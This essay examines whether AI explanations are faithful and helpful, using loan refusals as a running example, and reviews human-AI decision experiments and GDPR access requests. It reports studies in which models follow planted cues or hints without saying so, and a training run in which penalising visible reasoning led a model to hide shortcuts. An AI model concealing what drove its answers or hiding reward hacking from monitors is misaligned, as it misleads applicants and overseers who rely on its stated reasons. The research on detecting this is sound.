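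Researchers have mostly studied the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, because it splits the problem into smaller ones and the model takes in its own earlier words as it produces the next. A chain of thought can therefore be one of the causes of a decision, unlike a letter that the model writes afterwards to explain it. However, information can also reach the answer through the network's internal layers without appearing in the text.

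### Planting a cue

Nobody has a complete record of a language model's reasons to compare its text with. Researchers get around this by planting a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers C. If the model switches to C, the cue very probably made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it. The usual measure is

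share acknowledged = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

At the bank, the cue might be an employee's note in the file, such as "I'd turn this one down." If the model follows the note but mentions only debt in its explanation, the applicant never learns that someone's unexplained opinion decided the case.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported an early and influential result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never included the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

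Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of cue on newer models trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

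### What the measurements of 2026 add

Young gave 12 models with publicly downloadable weights 498 questions containing the same six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size.

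These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, 39% in Anthropic's and 59% in one by Chua and Evans. Young's cues were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Even within Young's study, the rate depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 98.9% under a method that began with a keyword search. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness rate for a bank's model unless the bank also describes the cues and the judge.

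How often the reasoning acknowledged a cue also depended on the kind of cue. It acknowledged 79.4% of the effective cues that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for cues claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An employee's note in a loan file most resembles the professor's opinion, which the reasoning left out almost half the time.

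An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which can leave out even more than the reasoning does. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a cue, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither.

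| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the cue | Cue appears in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The two models with the most open reasoning almost never repeated the acknowledgement in their answers. The keyword counts are rough, because a word such as "source" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons and paraphrases aren't counted. Still, none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the keywords. A bank that uses such a model should keep the reasoning and compare each letter with it, since the letter alone may omit something that the model wrote in its reasoning.

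### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend chains of thought by arguing that the cue test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network performs many calculations in parallel, so an account of a few sentences has to leave most of them out.

When they replaced reasoning that had failed the cue test with three dots, one small model's answer changed in up to 60% of cases. The reasoning had therefore affected the answer in those cases, even though it never mentioned the cue. They also found that part of a cue's influence can pass through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For instance, the employee's note might lead the bank's model to write a long paragraph about debt, and that paragraph would be a real step in the decision if it then led to the refusal.

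Their other argument is that more attempts often bring the cue to light. If a model produces n explanations after following a cue, and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% with 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for the less obvious cues. But even a high figure is compatible with explanations that usually omit the cue. If only 10 explanations out of 100 mention it, the chance that 16 of them include at least one mention is already 84%. An applicant gets one letter, so the rate for a single explanation is the one that matters to them.

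Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but whether the omission is acceptable depends on what is left out. Barez and colleagues ask that each step affect the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the steps include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, although a record of unsound reasoning can still be faithful. The letter about debt would fail this standard if it omitted the note that turned an approval into a refusal, but it could leave out thousands of minor influences.

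Some written steps fail the first requirement. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct length, 13 cm, to calculate the perimeter without correcting the error. It may also give the same answer after researchers delete a step, because the network can reach the result in several ways. For example, it may find the square root of 144 by both recalling the answer and calculating it.

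A model's written reasoning is more likely to affect its answer when the task is difficult. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. A model probably needs written steps to add up a year of irregular payslips, but it may react to a large debt without them, and the reasoning it then writes might not affect its decision.

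Borderline loan applicants may get the least reliable accounts. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that the reasoning step leading to the answer is less faithful when the model is less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across the models and datasets tested. It finds no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers, so a bank can't infer from a model's accuracy in predicting repayment that its stated reasons are the real ones.

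### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less faithful without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of one such case. During a training run, a penalty for getting a high score without doing the task as intended was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

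Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which the model's reasoning was visible when a penalty was calculated. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden when the penalty was calculated, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

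Google's run did not involve credit, but its result is a warning for lenders. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning an applicant's nationality, the model might still use nationality but stop mentioning it. The letters would look better, but an inspector reading them would find less evidence that nationality had affected the decision.

The opposite approach is to train models to acknowledge what influenced them. Siegel and Turpin report in *Beyond the Black Box* that models trained this way almost always acknowledged the cues they exploited, while ordinary models rarely did. But developers have to know which influences to train for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted cues but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. So success with known cues is weak evidence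 that a letter would reveal an influence nobody had thought of.

### Reading the network instead of its text

Researchers can also ignore the model's text and trace the calculation inside the network. They record the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce as it processes a prompt. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so a second network re-expresses the activations as a small number of *features*, each of which usually responds to something recognisable, such as numbers near 36. The researchers then calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the final answer, and map these effects in a diagram called a *circuit*. They check the circuit by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

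Tracing a model's internal computation can reveal a difference between what the model did and what it wrote. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of features recalled the approximate result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps appeared to reach 4 by calculation, but the circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

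In 2025 such tracing was slow and incomplete even for short prompts, and a loan file with payslips and bank statements can run to thousands of words. A circuit that covers only part of the calculation might miss the part that decided the case.

By late 2026 researchers had tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, which saves much of the work of interpreting them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present one in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It describes how the model's internal reasoning develops at each word of a chain of thought, and a classifier uses these descriptions to detect where the chain of thought becomes unfaithful.

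Descriptions that are easy to read may still not explain a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally in a model. All three had previously helped researchers find behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not test circuits, which are meant to show this connection.

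Changing the prompt and running the model again worked better. When Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code, it misstated the range of numbers the code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the labels "max" and "min" in the code caused the error, an automated investigator replaced them with "a" and "b". The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2. It establishes which part of the prompt made the difference, but doesn't reveal the calculation inside the network.

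### What the bank could tell the applicant

Karvonen and colleagues found no support for giving a model's account of itself more weight than another model's account of it. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so neither seemed to have private knowledge of itself. Other researchers have found some such knowledge in tests with planted cues, and larger models may differ. For now, a bank has no good reason to trust the letter more just because the model that made the decision also wrote it.

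The EU Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A circuit fits this requirement most closely, because researchers derive it from the model's calculation itself. But a diagram of hundreds of features would be as useless to most applicants as the complex formula that the Court considered insufficient. Many banks also couldn't produce one, because a bank that rents a model from another company usually can't inspect its internals. An auditor with access could still turn one finding into a sentence such as "the model treated the employee's note as a reason to refuse". If the auditor confirmed the finding by suppressing the relevant feature, the applicant could use it to contest the decision.

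The legal case for accepting generated reasons is that the Court wants an explanation people can understand and doesn't necessarily require the full algorithm. Some developers of legal AI have their models work through a legal rule, the facts and a conclusion before predicting a judgment, and Barez and colleagues note that these developers present the results as more explainable. Reasons in this form resemble the justification that Górski thinks applicants are owed, and an applicant can dispute each step. The law also accepts reasons from loan officers, even though they can't report all the thinking behind a decision.

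Barez and colleagues warn, however, that a plausible legal argument can conceal the bias that produced the result. CK, the customer refused a phone contract, also received a readable explanation that was apparently false. The EU Court's test and the American rules on credit refusals both require the real reasons, so a lender can't rely on an unchecked letter. Neither test depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation, as long as it is true.

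The bank can check a stated reason by changing that factor in the file and running the model again. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which changes the factors a chain of thought presents as decisive and examines whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the bank's model refuses an application in 28 of 30 runs, and the bank's draft letter gives debt as the reason. If the model refuses only 3 times in 30 once the bank lowers the debt in the file, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that a lower debt would probably have led to approval. If it still refuses 27 times, the letter is wrong and the bank shouldn't send it. The repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same file. This variation also gives the applicant a new ground for contesting the refusal, since a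 different run might have approved them.

This test can expose false reasons but can't find ones the letter leaves out, so the bank also has to vary things the letter doesn't mention, such as the employee's note and the applicant's name and address. Even then, the bank can rule out only the influences it tests, so it should not write that nothing else mattered. The results show which facts changed the decision, but not the model's full procedure, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough to satisfy the "actually applied" requirement.

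If an employee makes the decision and the model only drafts the letter, the letter has to give the employee's reasons. A letter that gives debt as the reason is true if the employee refused the loan because of the debt, whatever happened inside the model, but not if the employee just accepted the model's recommendation and signed.

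## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A true explanation is useful only if the person who gets it can do something with it. At a bank, that person may be a loan officer who has to decide with the model's advice, or an applicant the bank has turned down. Researchers have run many experiments on people in the officer's position, but the evidence on applicants and customers mostly records what companies send them when they ask.

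Most research on explanations doesn't test them with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. A keyword search can miss some studies, and some papers, such as those that prove theorems about SHAP, don't need a study with people.

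### Better than the AI alone

People usually make better decisions with an AI's advice than without it. But if the AI would do better still on its own, the person is making the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
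|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice helped people on both tasks, but people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

This comparison changes how to interpret many earlier results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies, including one on loan defaults, in which people became more accurate when an AI explained its advice. In all eight, the AI would have done better alone, so the explanations may have helped simply by persuading people to follow it.

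Researchers therefore also measure over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accept. For a yes-or-no decision, the two measures are connected:

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice accepted) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose a bank's model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, loan officers accept 85% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they decide 68 + 12 = 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they decide 72 + 8 = 80 correctly. The explanations make no difference to accuracy here, but they would if the economy changed and the model was right on only 60 applications. Officers who accepted advice at the same rates would then decide 51 + 24 = 75 cases correctly without explanations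 and 54 + 16 = 70 with them.

### Explanations that win agreement

Bansal and colleagues found something close to this pattern. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had room to improve on the other. Most participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

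On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which is not a significant difference. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had prepared the explanations by hand.

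For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's first choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

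In one attempted remedy, the software also showed the evidence for the AI's second choice when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain verdicts less often, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes without help from the software.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well they performed. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-prepared adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

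Professionals might check more carefully than people paid a few cents per answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states; 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

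Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce this harm. The clinicians' medical knowledge did not protect them from the biased model's advice, although advocates of explanation rely on people being able to compare such advice with what they already know.

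Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that clinicians need better tools that explain a model's decisions in a way they can understand. Clearer explanations might have helped these clinicians, but the clear, hand-prepared explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve accuracy either.

### Reading a model without noticing its mistakes

A model that people can read directly might seem safer than one with an explanation added afterwards. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

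The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked well enough for ordinary apartments. But the last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high, and anyone who could see the formula could tell why.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But for ordinary apartments, they followed those prices no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not. A second experiment, which cut the prices to a tenth to match typical American homes, gave the same results.

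This is a problem for DARPA's reasoning that a better mental model leads to better performance. Participants who saw the short formula gained a better mental model, as measured by their predictions, but did not make better decisions.

The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's estimates and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

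These results do not undermine Rudin's case for readable models when the reader is an auditor. An auditor with an afternoon to study the formula could object to the bathroom rule before anyone used it. A loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants in the experiments, and a note that a case is unusual may help the officer more than the whole formula would.

### When checking is cheap

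People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. If an explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do, they have little reason to check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

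The line showing the route through the maze did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which are slow to solve by eye, people who saw the line accepted fewer. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information but did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze. In another version, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

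This can explain why highlighted words helped Bansal and colleagues' participants so little. A short beer review is easy to read, and someone who wants to check the highlighted words has to read it anyway.

An explanation is also easy to check only if there is something to check it against. A line through a wall is plainly wrong, but most explanations of a loan decision offer no such obvious check. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant, and SHAP attributes −12 points to a debt of £12,000. The officer can compare that figure with a bank statement in a few seconds and may discover that the debt is really £8,000. The explanation makes this kind of error easier to find, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

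Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. Participants did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. A bank that chose explanations by asking staff which they liked could therefore choose badly.

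### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either figure. The team suggests that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

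That advice is too broad if it means that explanations never matter. The average effect can be close to zero because some explanations help and others harm, as the maze experiments suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may depend on other conditions, such as the type of AI, and that they had too few studies to find out.

Their update of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI and finds more favourable results for explanations. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of this work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). People's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

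This is the best evidence so far that explanations from current systems help users, but it has two weaknesses. First, it compares people using AI with people working alone, so the larger gains could again come from people following an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a similar link when they compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. Second, they call the analysis exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and they made no correction for testing so many factors.

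Medical studies show how much the results depend on study design. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people agree with everything the AI said would also have done well.

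### What people get when they ask

Customers and applicants first have to obtain an explanation. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recruited volunteers insured by 26 home insurance companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each volunteer asked their own insurer how it set their premium, citing Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The insurers did not know the requests were part of a study, so they presumably answered as they would any well-informed customer.

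Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor. The other 21 named at least one, such as the customer's address or age. Dexe and colleagues counted only four insurers that explained how any of the factors affected the price. In Sweden, the replies took between two hours and two and a half months.

One Swedish reply was fairly typical. The insurer wrote that it used all the data it had, including the customer's address, household size, age and earlier claims. It described the general purpose of insurance but declined to reveal its formulas because they were critical to its business. The customer would learn which facts to check but not whether, say, their address had raised the price.

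Other insurers questioned whether the right applied. A Finnish company replied that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another replied that an employee took part in the calculation and made the final decision, so the decision was not automated. These arguments may be legally correct, but the customer cannot easily test them.

One of the plainest replies may have been the most useful for finding errors. A Danish insurer listed the details it had used for that customer, such as "Number of people: 2" and the type of roof, along with the exact price reductions. It did not explain how its calculation worked, but a customer who lived with three other people would have seen at once that the number was wrong, much as participants in the maze experiments saw the line go through the wall.

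Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, asked data protection authorities what organisations provide in response to access requests. Authorities in 21 of 30 countries returned the survey. Of the ten that answered a question about whether people get a description of how the algorithm works, 70% indicated that they do not. Yet 69% of those that answered a separate question considered such a description essential. More than half (58%) indicated that people do learn which category or profile the organisation has put them in.

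The survey records what officials believe happens, and many of them could not answer, but its results agree with the insurers' replies. People can often find out what data an organisation holds, but much less often what it does with the data. Custers and Heijne also found that organisations use trade secrets to block or limit requests.

Both studies use evidence collected between 2018 and 2021, before the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on explanations and trade secrets. Companies may give better answers now. Researchers could find out how much the ruling has changed their answers by sending the same request to the same 26 insurers again.

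### Whether people understand the explanation, and whether they win

A few experiments have asked ordinary people to judge the kinds of explanation a company might send. Dexe and colleagues cite work by Binns and others in which people thought it more just to be told which factors had influenced a decision, or what change would have altered it, than to be told about a similar case. The review of medical imaging describes a study of 118 people without medical expertise, in which counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that people understand counterfactuals more easily when they give a range of values that would change the decision instead of a single value.

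These results support giving a refused applicant a counterfactual, preferably with a range. But an applicant can understand a statement about their income and still miss a typing error in their recorded debt. Satisfaction is even weaker evidence than understanding that an explanation has helped. The psychologists Wilson and Keil, whose paper Dexe and colleagues discuss, observe that most everyday explanations are surprisingly shallow and that people accept them anyway.

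None of these studies counted successful challenges. The insurance volunteers asked how their premiums worked but didn't dispute them, and Custers and Heijne surveyed authorities rather than people who had won or lost a case. We therefore can't tell from these studies how many refused applicants find an error because of an explanation, ask for a review and get a different decision, or how often an American refusal notice leads to a correction.

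A lender could test whether explanations help by giving randomly chosen groups of refused applicants different information, such as a copy of their data, a list of reasons or a counterfactual. It could then record how many in each group asked for a review, how many reviews changed the decision, and how many of those changes an independent reviewer considered correct. The last figure matters because an explanation that encouraged everyone to complain would produce more successful challenges without making people better at recognising a wrong decision.

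### What the laboratory can and cannot tell an applicant

Laboratory participants differ from a refused applicant in ways that could make explanations either more or less useful. The applicant knows their own debts and address history far better than a volunteer knows an apartment in New York, so they should find it easier to spot wrong data. They also have more than 50 cents at stake and don't want the model to be right, which may make them harder to persuade. But an applicant who disagrees with the model has to write to the bank, wait, and convince someone there, while a volunteer can just choose another answer.

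The over-reliance experiments also require tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating the price an apartment sold for or finding the way out of a maze. Whether a bank should count length of residence has no such answer, so these experiments can't measure whether an explanation helps someone argue that it should or shouldn't. An explanation might help a great deal with that even if it doesn't improve accuracy in a laboratory.

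The laboratory evidence applies more directly to the employee who reviews the refusal when an applicant demands human intervention. That employee sees the model's advice and perhaps an explanation of it, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did. Explanations made those participants more likely to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. The applicant might read the explanation, find a good objection and still lose because the same explanation had convinced the reviewer.

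The experiments suggest some precautions. The reviewer could assess the application before seeing the model's recommendation, as participants did in the third apartment experiment. The software could point out what is unusual about the case and show each figure next to the document it came from, so that checking takes seconds. The bank could include some files in which it knows the model is wrong and count how many its reviewers approve without correction.
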